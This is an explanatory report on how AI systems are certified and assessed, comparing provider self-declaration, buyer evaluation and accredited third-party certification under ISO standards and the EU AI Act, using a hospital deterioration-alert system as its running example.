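# Third-Party Certification and Buyer Self-Assessment of AI Systems

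## What conformity means and who can judge it

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. It includes laboratory tests, inspections, audits and certificates, and it applies to toys and electrical goods as well as software. An organisation that buys an artificial intelligence (AI) system can rely on the judgement of an outside body, such as a certifier or a regulator. It can also accept the word of the provider, the organisation that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Or it can have its own staff score the system against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with the evidence each one requires. Each route can lead to the conclusion that the system meets the requirements, but the routes rely on different evidence and often assess different things.

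A hospital, for example, may want to buy software that alerts staff when a patient is deteriorating. The software computes a risk score for each patient on a ward from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic health record. When the score passes a threshold, a nurse receives an alert and checks the patient. The aim is to find patients who are about to need intensive care, or to die, while staff can still act. Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate, according to Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. If the software misses these patients, staff may be falsely reassured. If it raises too many false alarms, nurses start to ignore it. The hospital cannot examine how the product works and has only the provider's documentation, a demonstration and a price.

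### The information gap

The provider knows which hospitals supplied the training data, how many versions its engineers tried, which patients the model ranked badly and why it chose the threshold. The hospital buying the system knows this only if the provider discloses it.

Economists classify goods by when buyers learn their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* uses clothes as the example of a good that buyers inspect before paying, and wine as one whose quality they discover afterwards. With a credence good, the buyer may never find out. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car repair after which the engine runs again, but the driver cannot tell whether it needed a new part or only an adjustment. A deterioration alert is partly a credence good. The hospital can count alerts and deaths after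 purchase, but when a nurse answers an alert and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether that patient would have got worse without the visit.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that sellers publish favourable results and withhold the rest. In theory, disclosure should solve the problem without outside help, because good providers would publish their results and buyers would assume the worst of those who didn't. The researchers built a small artificial market to see how buyers cope with selective disclosure. In each round, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which stood for how well it would work on new cases. Participants who saw only the accuracy score made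 better choices than those who saw neither, though the advantage shrank when the market had many poor systems. Those who saw both scores avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten, and ended about 20% worse off than if they had delegated everything. The percentages will not apply to buyers such as hospital purchasing committees, because the participants were individuals in a simulation. But the experiment distinguishes the problem of getting information from the problem of knowing how to use it.

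### What an assessor demonstrates

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for the field, gives the standard definition of conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The assessment can also show that they are not fulfilled. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", so if the hospital never writes down how many false alarms its nurses can tolerate, no assessor can find the alert in breach of that limit.

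*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual sequence. Someone sets the requirements. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and someone decides whether that evidence is enough. A responsible body then issues a statement, called an attestation, and may repeat some of the checks later to keep it valid. Carnahan and Phelps warn that the result is only as good as the requirements behind it. In their example, a coffee pot standard covers only the safety of the cord and not the heating element, so a pass does not mean that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, if a deterioration alert is assessed only on data security and documentation, a pass does not show that it detects deterioration.

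### First, second and third party

ISO divides assessments by who carries them out:

- In **first-party assessment** the provider judges its own product.
- In **second-party assessment** the judge is a person or organisation with a "user interest" in the product, which in this case means the hospital.
- In **third-party assessment** the judge is independent of the provider and has no user interest either.

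The third party is usually a certifier, and a national accreditation body may vouch for its competence. The third party is independent only in a narrow sense. As NIST notes in a presentation, it has no interest in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment.

The type of assessment depends on whom the assessor acts for and who controls the work. A consultancy that audits the alert on the provider's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even if the two companies are legally separate. If it audits the alert for the hospital on the same terms, it is doing second-party work. A hospital can also be the first party. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that builds its own alert and runs it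 under its own name is therefore the provider, and its assessment of that alert is first-party.

Regulators are hard to classify in this scheme. ISO counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties because they represent users. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, clears some medical software for sale. To a hospital, though, such a regulator looks much more like a certifier, because it does not work for the hospital and has not seen its wards.

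ISO calls a first-party attestation a declaration and a third-party attestation a certification, but notes that there is no corresponding term for an attestation by the second party, the buyer. A hospital can assess a system as carefully as any certifier and still have no recognised document recording the result, which makes it harder for other hospitals to use. ISO also cautions that an attestation of any kind does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee. A hospital that wants a remedy if the alert fails has to write the requirement into the contract.

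### Two meanings of "self-assessment"

The most common confusion in this area is over who carries out a "self-assessment". The European Union's *CE marking* page uses the term for manufacturers evaluating their own products without an outside body, where the law allows it. By putting the CE mark on a product, the manufacturer states that the product met EU requirements when it went on the market. When a hospital speaks of self-assessment, it usually means that its own staff will judge another company's product.

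A CE mark on a deterioration alert may record only the provider's opinion of its own product. If the law required an outside check, a four-digit number beside the mark identifies the notified body, a certifier that an EU member state has designated for the purpose. The buyer has not assessed the product in either case. A hospital that sees a mark without a number and ticks "independently assessed" in its rubric has recorded the provider's own verdict as an independent one. A provider's answers to the hospital's own questionnaire are also first-party statements until someone at the hospital checks them.

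### Processes, product and site

A buyer who knows who judged the alert may still not know what they judged. ISO's list of things that can be assessed includes products, processes, data, claims, persons and whole organisations. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, applies that list to AI. Buyers mostly encounter three of these.

**The provider's processes** are how it collects data, tests new releases and handles complaints. An assessor who examines these processes issues a management-system certificate, which covers the organisation and not any one product. Examining processes makes technical sense because nobody can test software exhaustively. CEN-CENELEC report that, for this reason, assessors under the older EU medical-device rules wanted to see how a company developed its software and monitored it after sale.

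An assessor judges **the system as shipped**, meaning one version of the software, against its intended purpose. The AI Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve that purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An alert intended for adult wards can perform well by this definition and still be of no use in a children's hospital.

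**The system in use at one site** is the same software plus the hospital's patients, data feeds and chosen threshold, and the nurses who answer the alerts.

A provider can pass an audit of its processes even if its product performs poorly. For example, it might document every dataset, test every release and log every complaint, but still sell a model that ranks patients badly. Its auditors would have no grounds to object, because a requirement to measure accuracy does not set a minimum level of accuracy.

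The hospital example has data on the step from the product to the site. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing achieves 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, sells a deterioration score and has reported results from three sites that average 0.80. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled seven outside studies of the score, covering 542,983 patient encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.79, so Epic's figure is about right on average.

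However, an average does not show how well a model will perform at a particular hospital. Edelson and colleagues measured the same score at seven campuses of a single health system and found values from 0.727 to 0.856. The lowest came from a small campus with the oldest patients and the highest rates of transfer to intensive care. There the model would put a pair of patients in the wrong order about 27 times in 100, compared with the 20 implied by Epic's average. One of the study's listed affiliations is a company, AgileMD, which is a reason for caution about its ranking of rival products, but less so about the spread of one product across campuses. Sometimes outside studies do not reproduce even the average. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, while Patel and colleagues pooled three outside studies and got 0.65.

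A model that ranks patients equally well everywhere can be workable on one ward and useless on another, because the share of alerts that are right depends on how common deterioration is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software flags 50% of the readings that precede a deterioration and wrongly flags 9% of the others. On a ward where 3% of readings precede a deterioration, 10,000 readings produce 150 correct alerts and 873 false ones, so about one alert in seven is right. On a ward where 1% do, the same number of readings produces 50 correct alerts and 891 false ones, so about one in nineteen is right.

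The hospital's own settings matter as much. Edelson and colleagues found that with Epic's threshold at 41, the score flagged 33.5% of all admissions and caught 82% of those in which the patient deteriorated, with a median warning of 31 hours. With the threshold at 54, it flagged only 10.5% of admissions, but it caught only 54% of those in which the patient deteriorated, and the median warning fell to one hour. Whether the same software meets a hospital's needs therefore depends on the threshold the hospital chooses and on how many nurses it can send to check flagged patients.

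If the requirement is that fewer patients die, a system's accuracy is little evidence that it conforms. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that early warning scores have moderate-to-good predictive accuracy, but finds only limited and inconsistent evidence that patient outcomes are better in hospitals that use them.

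ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about results that already exist, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An outside body can verify what the alert achieved at the provider's three sites. Judging whether it will work on a particular ward requires local validation, a test on the buyer's own data, users and workflow, which only the hospital has.

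### Gaming, change and buyer capacity

Even a careful, honest and well-documented approach to assessment can leave the hospital with a bad alert. Three tests identify the most likely reasons.

The test of **gaming** is whether a provider can improve its verdict without improving its system. For example, a provider could try its alert at ten hospitals and report only the best three. An approach does well if the easiest way to pass is to meet the requirement, even for a provider that knows the whole method in advance and cares only about passing.

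The test of **change** is whether the verdict stays true. An assessor judges one version on one date, and the provider may update the model afterwards. The hospital can also change while the model stays the same. It may admit older patients or replace its laboratory system, or its nurses may learn to ignore the alert. An approach does well if the verdict names the version and conditions it covers, someone is responsible for monitoring both, and an important change leads to a new assessment before staff have relied on the old one for long.

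**Buyer capacity** means the staff, data, money and access that an approach requires from the organisation using it. An approach does well on this criterion if even a small hospital without a data scientist can correctly judge a system for its own wards, or can at least understand someone else's judgement and see which questions it leaves open.

These tests conflict. A short public rubric suits the small hospital, but it also gives every provider the questions in advance. Hidden test cases from the hospital's own records are much harder to prepare for, but someone has to assemble them and replace them once the provider has seen them.

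## How an accredited body certifies an AI system

Suppose the company that sells the deterioration alert sends the hospital a certificate. The hospital did not choose the certifier or see its auditors at work, so it has little direct reason to trust the certificate. Accreditation is meant to provide that reason. A national body checks the certifier, much as the certifier checks the provider.

### The accreditation chain

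Certification starts with the national accreditation body, which assesses certifiers and laboratories and formally recognises those that are competent and impartial. European Accreditation, the association of these bodies in Europe, says a national body must have no conflict of interest with the certifier applying to it and be free from commercial and financial pressure. CEN-CENELEC call accreditation the "last level of public control" in the system, and the only level above it consists of agreements between accreditation bodies to recognise each other's work. According to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), accreditation by a member of the Global Accreditation Cooperation gives extra assurance that customers and regulators in other countries will respect a certificate.

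Each link in the chain has its own standard. ISO publishes them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), hence the double prefix.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assessing certifiers and laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluating and certifying a product |
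| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditing how an organisation works |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Additions to 17021-1 for AI |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Carrying out tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that provide, develop or use AI | Managing their own AI work |

CEN-CENELEC identify 17065, the product standard, as the preferred basis for third-party assessment of systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The amount of work behind a product certificate can vary greatly between certification schemes. Some schemes combine an initial test with an assessment of the supplier's quality management and later checks on samples from the factory and the open market, while others consist only of type testing, in which an assessor tests a specimen of the product (ISO, 2012, introduction). Under type testing, an assessor could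 test just one version of the alert, once.

ISO leaves the content of each scheme to its owner. Accreditation under 17065 is therefore evidence that a certifier applies its scheme competently and impartially, but not that the scheme is strict. The 2012 edition of 17065 remains in force, but a revision has reached the final-draft stage (ISO, 2026).

### From application to decision

The provider of the alert could apply for a management-system certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1. The Philippine accreditation body's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021) turns that standard into questions for certifiers.

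**Scoping.** The provider proposes a scope, lists its sites and outsourced work, and names any consultant who helped it set up the management system. The certifier works out which skills its audit team needs and how long the audit will take. It can turn down the application but has to explain why. It also asks whether the provider will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. Under 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, the audit cannot go ahead if the certifier thinks the missing material is essential. A provider can therefore obtain a certificate without showing the auditors its code or training data if the certifier thinks they are not essential to the audit.

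**Document review.** In stage 1, the auditors read the provider's documentation and check whether the provider is ready for a full audit. For example, they check whether the provider audits itself and whether its managers review the results. They warn the provider of any weaknesses that could count against it later.

**Audit.** Stage 2 takes place at the provider's premises. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records, but they see only a sample. If the provider made twenty software releases in the past year, for example, the auditors might pick three and ask for the validation record of each. At the closing meeting they have to tell the provider that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain.

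If the auditors find that a requirement isn't met, they record a nonconformity, stating the requirement and the evidence. They may not suggest a cause or a solution, because they could later have to judge their own advice. The provider has to analyse the cause and propose a correction. For a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the correction works before it grants the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the provider's plan for correcting it.

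**Decision.** Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. This gives the certifier a chance to catch an auditor who was too lenient or overlooked a requirement. But the decision-maker works mainly from the auditors' report, so is unlikely to notice a problem the auditors never recorded.

Product certification under 17065 follows a similar order, from application through evaluation and review to a decision. The main difference is that the certifier evaluates the product itself. An evaluator could run the alert on test cases, or use a laboratory's results, and compare its accuracy with any minimum the scheme sets.

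### Surveillance and withdrawal

A management-system certificate normally runs for three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance auditors review complaints, earlier nonconformities and any changes, but cover only representative parts of the organisation. The auditor and decision-maker are also less separate during surveillance. According to the Philippine checklist, the certifier can keep a certificate in force on the audit leader's positive conclusion alone if the leader has no serious problem to report and the certifier monitors its auditors' work.

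Between annual visits, the provider has to report changes that may affect its management system. The checklist's examples include a new owner, new key staff, new sites and major changes to processes, but not new product versions. A provider can release several versions in that time.

The certifier suspends the certificate if the provider persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the provider has not fixed the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, so a hospital that finds the provider ignoring reports of missed patients can take its evidence there.

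### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes that an organisation uses to provide, develop or use AI. According to ISO, it covers risk, data protection, data quality, security, ethics, and the validation and verification of algorithms. The organisation writes a statement of applicability, which records which of the standard's controls it applies. A 42001 certificate means that auditors sampled this system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard.

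That is useful to a hospital, because a provider that investigates complaints and tests each release is more likely to discover that its alert misses patients. But the auditors judge the provider partly by its own rules, because the audit criteria in 17021-1 include the processes and documentation that the provider has developed. In stage 2, the auditors see performance figures and compare them with the provider's own objectives and targets.

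Such an audit can even favour the worse product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one provider's procedure requires an AUROC of at least 0.65 for release, and the provider releases a model that scores 0.66, with complete records. The auditors find no nonconformity. A second provider requires at least 0.80 and releases a model that scores 0.78 without the required sign-off. The auditors record a nonconformity, although this model ranks patients much better than the first.

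ISO requires the certifier to state on the certificate that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A provider that prints "ISO 42001 certified" on the alert is therefore claiming more than its certificate allows. The certificate also does not show that the provider obeys the law. The auditors consider whether the management system can keep the provider within its legal duties, but the Philippine checklist specifies that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

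A product certifier working under 17065 can use a 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks on the provider's processes, but it would still need separate evidence about the alert.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

Certifiers were already auditing quality and information security under ISO/IEC 17021-1 when ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, says that AI management systems are a new certification market and that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria.

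Each auditor must have a university-level education or equivalent training, and four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection. At least one year of experience must relate to AI systems. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of relevant training, and must have completed ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years. The team as a whole must be competent in the areas of AI that the audit covers, but individual auditors don't have to know every area. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed.

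A team leader normally needs experience of three audits under 42001, but until 2027 ISO accepts three information-security audits instead. This makes sense because few people have audited AI management, though a leader can therefore be new to the subject.

To protect its independence, a certifier also may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits or outsource the certification work. These requirements all concern how the auditors work and what they know. A certifier can meet them all without measuring the accuracy of any model, because 42001 does not require it.

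### DEKRA and the difference between accreditation and designation

On 10 March 2026, the testing and certification company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for AI biometric systems under the AI Act. DEKRA described itself as the first body to receive this accreditation, which covers remote biometric systems (those that identify people at a distance), emotion recognition systems, and systems that sort people into categories by physical or behavioural traits.

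DEKRA calls itself a "certification body" in the headline of its announcement, while one of its executives calls it a "laboratory". These are different roles in the certification process, with different standards, and the announcement does not name the standard the Council used. A buyer who wants to know what DEKRA is accredited to do would have to check the scope of its accreditation.

DEKRA also wrote that it was now "authorized" to conduct conformity assessment, and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* repeated the word. But accreditation alone does not make DEKRA a notified body, because a member state must designate it. The two are easy to confuse because governments can also use 17065 as the criteria for designation, as ISO notes. DEKRA's announcement does not mention designation, but a buyer can check for it in the list of notified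 bodies that Article 35 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and keep current (EU, 2024). The list must include each body's number and the activities for which it has been notified.

The announcement urged manufacturers to obtain certification before the Act's rules for high-risk systems took effect in August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act, which will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

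Other certifiers are entering the market. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported in October that BSI had launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks. Launching a scheme does not make a certifier accredited or designated to run it. Accreditation for one kind of work does not extend to another, so a buyer offered a certificate from a new scheme should ask whether the certifier's accreditation covers that scheme.

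The hospital's case is more complicated because many medical products already need assessment by a notified body under medical-device law. In 2024 CEN-CENELEC found it unclear whether such a body would need a separate designation to also assess the AI Act's requirements.

### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Management-system audits concentrate on processes, and product tests on results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to combine the two. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a prototype with four components:

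- a **responsibility matrix**, which sets out who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether to use AI at all to monitoring it after deployment
- an **interview protocol**, with questions for everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects
- a **maturity matrix**, a rubric that scores the process and the outcome separately at each stage, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
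- a **report template**, which includes recommendations and one of four overall grades.

The assessor gives the lowest grade when it has too little access to perform the evaluation. This lets it report that the provider withheld too much, whereas an ordinary certifier would issue no certificate and a buyer might never learn why.

The researchers tried the prototype on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, which had already decommissioned it. The other, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. They also gave six specialists in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

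The interviews uncovered problems that an accuracy test would have missed. The company had built the tagging tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. The developers had not adequately consulted the intended users, and one interviewee described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know what effect the model had on people's lives but had no way to find out. Both systems were harder to assess because some of the people who had made the early decisions had left.

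This is evidence that structured interviews can find real problems, but not that the whole method works. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they did not properly test the half of the rubric that scores outcomes. They also used the first system to develop the rubric that they then applied to it. They did not compare the method with another or follow the organisations to see whether they improved. The specialists mostly thought the prototype comprehensive and usable, but they had not used it, and the researchers had found them through professional contacts and referrals.

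The prototype is also outside the accreditation chain, because no accreditation body checks the people who use it. Its definition of "third party" is looser than ISO's. Assessors only need to come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company might qualify. Even so, one specialist, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

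### Where the chain can break

**Vague criteria** weaken every step of certification, because accreditation cannot make up for a requirement that nobody has defined. ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act’s conformity assessments* (December 2025), an article from the English chartered accountants' institute, reported that the Act's high-risk requirements still lacked harmonised standards, the European standards that would spell out how to meet them. A lawyer quoted in it raised the case of a business using ChatGPT to sort job applications, where it was unclear whether all the high-risk requirements would apply and who would be responsible for meeting them. If the law requires "appropriate" accuracy and no standard gives a figure, two competent certifiers can reach opposite verdicts on the same alert.

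**Auditors may lack the right AI skills** even when they meet the formal requirements. One year of AI-related work could mean a year on chatbots, which is poor preparation for judging how a provider validates a clinical risk score. The certifier can bring in a technical expert, but under 17021-1 the expert may only advise, not audit. Three of the six specialists Kim and colleagues interviewed thought that errors could arise from assessors' skills or inconsistent judgements, among other causes. One warned that the errors could be "quite severe" if the system was risky. An accreditation body can send observers to some audits, but not all.

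**A scope narrower than the buyer assumes** is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to miss, because the certificate can be genuine. The provider might hold a 42001 certificate for the office that develops its scheduling software, while a different team builds the alert. The certifier might be accredited for information security but not for AI management. DEKRA's accreditation for biometrics, for instance, would add nothing to a certificate for a deterioration alert. The hospital can find most of these gaps without a data scientist by reading the scope on the certificate, asking for the version of the statement of applicability that the certificate names, and checking with the accreditation body that the certifier's own scope covers this kind of work.

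## Self-declaration and outside assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems check their own systems, declare that the systems meet the law and add the CE mark. Outside assessment is required only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain regulated products.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and migration. The products are those, such as many medical devices, that already need outside assessment under other EU laws. The AI can be the product itself or a safety component of it.

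Besides the deterioration alert, a hospital might buy software that ranks job applicants and cameras that recognise confused patients who wander off a ward. The ranking software and the cameras have uses listed in the Act, while the alert is normally a medical device. Each of the three follows a different procedure.

### The decision path in Article 43

The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the text from before an amendment in July 2026, but the amendment replaced only the paragraph on regulated products. With that paragraph updated, a provider has up to three questions to answer:

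1. Does one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I cover the system? If so, the provider follows that law's own procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements to it, even if the system also has a listed use. The alert takes this route.
2. If not, is it a biometric system? If it isn't, the provider uses internal control, the procedure in Annex VI, without a notified body. The ranking software takes this route.
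3. If it is biometric, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place? If so, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If not, it needs a notified body, which follows Annex VII. The cameras fall here.

If the Commission has accepted a standard only with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part. The provider can normally choose any notified body, but a market surveillance authority does the assessment for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

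Before any conformity assessment, the provider decides whether a listed system is high-risk. If it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database, it does not need a conformity assessment. Authorities can ask to see the reasons. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, so the provider of the ranking software could not use it.

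### Internal control

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of Annex VI, sets out the provider's checks:

- The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which covers matters such as design control, testing, data management and incident reporting.
- It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These concern risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
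- It verifies that the way it designed the system, and the way it monitors the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and keeps the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the system goes on sale.

For these checks, the provider judges whether the earlier test results in the documentation are good enough, without testing the system again. Suppose the ranking software agrees with recruiters' past decisions in 88% of cases (an invented figure). If those recruiters favoured men, part of that figure reflects how well the software copies their bias. Although the Act requires the provider to look for such bias, and a careful provider would find it, a careless one could still report the 88%, complete every step of Annex VI and sign the declaration.

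### Assessment by a notified body

Under Annex VII, the provider sends a notified body the documentation for its quality management system and for each AI system it wants assessed. The provider must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and choosing the most lenient decision.

The notified body assesses the quality management system, then the technical documentation. It can have full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs this for its work. If the evidence is insufficient, it can ask the provider for more or for further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can have access to the trained model and its parameters only if every other reasonable way of verifying conformity has failed.

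If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate for a limited period. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically and can test the AI system during those audits.

Annex VII gives a notified body much more power than an auditor has under ISO/IEC 42001, where a provider can sometimes withhold its code and data. But like the auditor, the notified body starts from the provider's documents. If it finds the provider's test reports convincing, it can issue the certificate without running the system.

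### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Parliament and Council signed on 8 July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the delay was due to late standards and member states being slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements.

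A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital that buys an alert in 2029 could therefore receive one that nobody has assessed against the AI Act, although medical-device law would still apply. The hospital can check by asking the provider when the model first went on sale and whether the design has changed since.

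The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI component that only helps users, saves time or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also makes clear that a safety component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI to the product keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

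The outside assessment of other regulated products became broader. The earlier text of Article 43 gave the assessor of a regulated product Annex VII's powers over data, tests and models, but did not mention the provider's quality management system. The assessor must now examine that system and audit it periodically. The provider can include the AI Act's requirements in the quality system it already runs under product law.

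Notified bodies for medical devices and other products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, which settles a question CEN-CENELEC found unclear in 2024. Until then, they can assess AI requirements under their existing designation if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence. According to a recital, this interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends about six months before the rules for products apply. The amendment does not specify whether a body can continue these assessments while its application is pending.

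Notified bodies will be designated for specific kinds of AI, using codes in a new annex for the product law, the type of biometric system and the underlying technology. A body assessing the alert would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for machine learning on structured data, since the software works mainly on vital signs and laboratory results. The hospital can check a body's codes against the alert without technical knowledge.

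The Commission now also has a role before sale. Its AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of high-risk systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. This excludes most AI in regulated products, so biometric systems are the main candidates. The Commission must entrust the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly. The provider seems to lose its usual freedom to choose the assessor, though the European Union did not state this explicitly.

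### Which requirements have a standard

A harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that this legal effect comes from the standard's citation in the Official Journal, not from the standard itself. The provider still has to obey the law, but it can point to a recognised method instead of defending its own in detail. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the law, and the presumption is weak if the annex is vague. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.

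The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and described it as part of a broader suite of standards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development.

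| Requirement | Article | Presumption of conformity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | None |
| Data and data governance | 10 | Partial, for data that reflect the setting of use |
| Technical documentation | 11 | None |
| Record-keeping | 12 | None |
| Transparency to the buyer | 13 | None |
| Human oversight | 14 | None |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 15 | Cybersecurity only, through other EU laws |
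| Quality management system | 17 | Yes, through EN 18286 |

The two partial entries come from Article 42 of the Act. A provider that trains and tests a system on data from the kind of place where buyers will use it is presumed to meet the Act's requirement for that aspect of its data, even without following a standard. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is also treated as meeting those of the AI Act where the two overlap. But the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, so this second provision doesn't apply to the alert.

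EN 18286, like ISO/IEC 42001, concerns how the provider runs its organisation. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But following the standard gives a provider no presumption that its alert is accurate.

The gap affects the hospital's three purchases differently. The maker of the cameras would need a notified body, because internal control for biometrics depends on standards for the system's own requirements, and EN 18286 does not supply them. The maker of the ranking software can use internal control with or without standards, but it has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and nobody reviews the decision before sale. A notified body assesses the alert under medical-device law, but it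 has no harmonised AI standard for judging accuracy.

New standards may not fully solve this. Bisconti and Galisai point out that testers need methods that give consistent results, but an AI model can produce different outputs from the same input, and small changes in the data can sharply reduce its performance. They also argue that a general AI standard cannot set meaningful thresholds for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general methods with specific standards for each sector. A standard for clinical triage could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated levels of prevalence, which is close to what the hospital needs to know about its alert.

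### Why the legislators chose self-assessment

The European Commission's *Recital 125* page explains why legislators limited outside assessment of the listed uses "at least in an initial phase", with biometrics as the only exception. They accepted that complex, high-risk systems call for an adequate procedure involving notified bodies, but certifiers' experience was in product safety, and the listed uses raise different kinds of risk.

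The case for self-declaration rests mainly on certifiers' limited capacity and does not depend on providers judging their own systems well. An engineer who has spent a career testing whether appliances overheat has little basis for deciding whether software that ranks applicants treats them fairly. If the law had required outside assessment for every listed use, providers could have waited in long queues or received certificates from people who did not understand the systems. The later delay in setting up assessment arrangements supports this concern.

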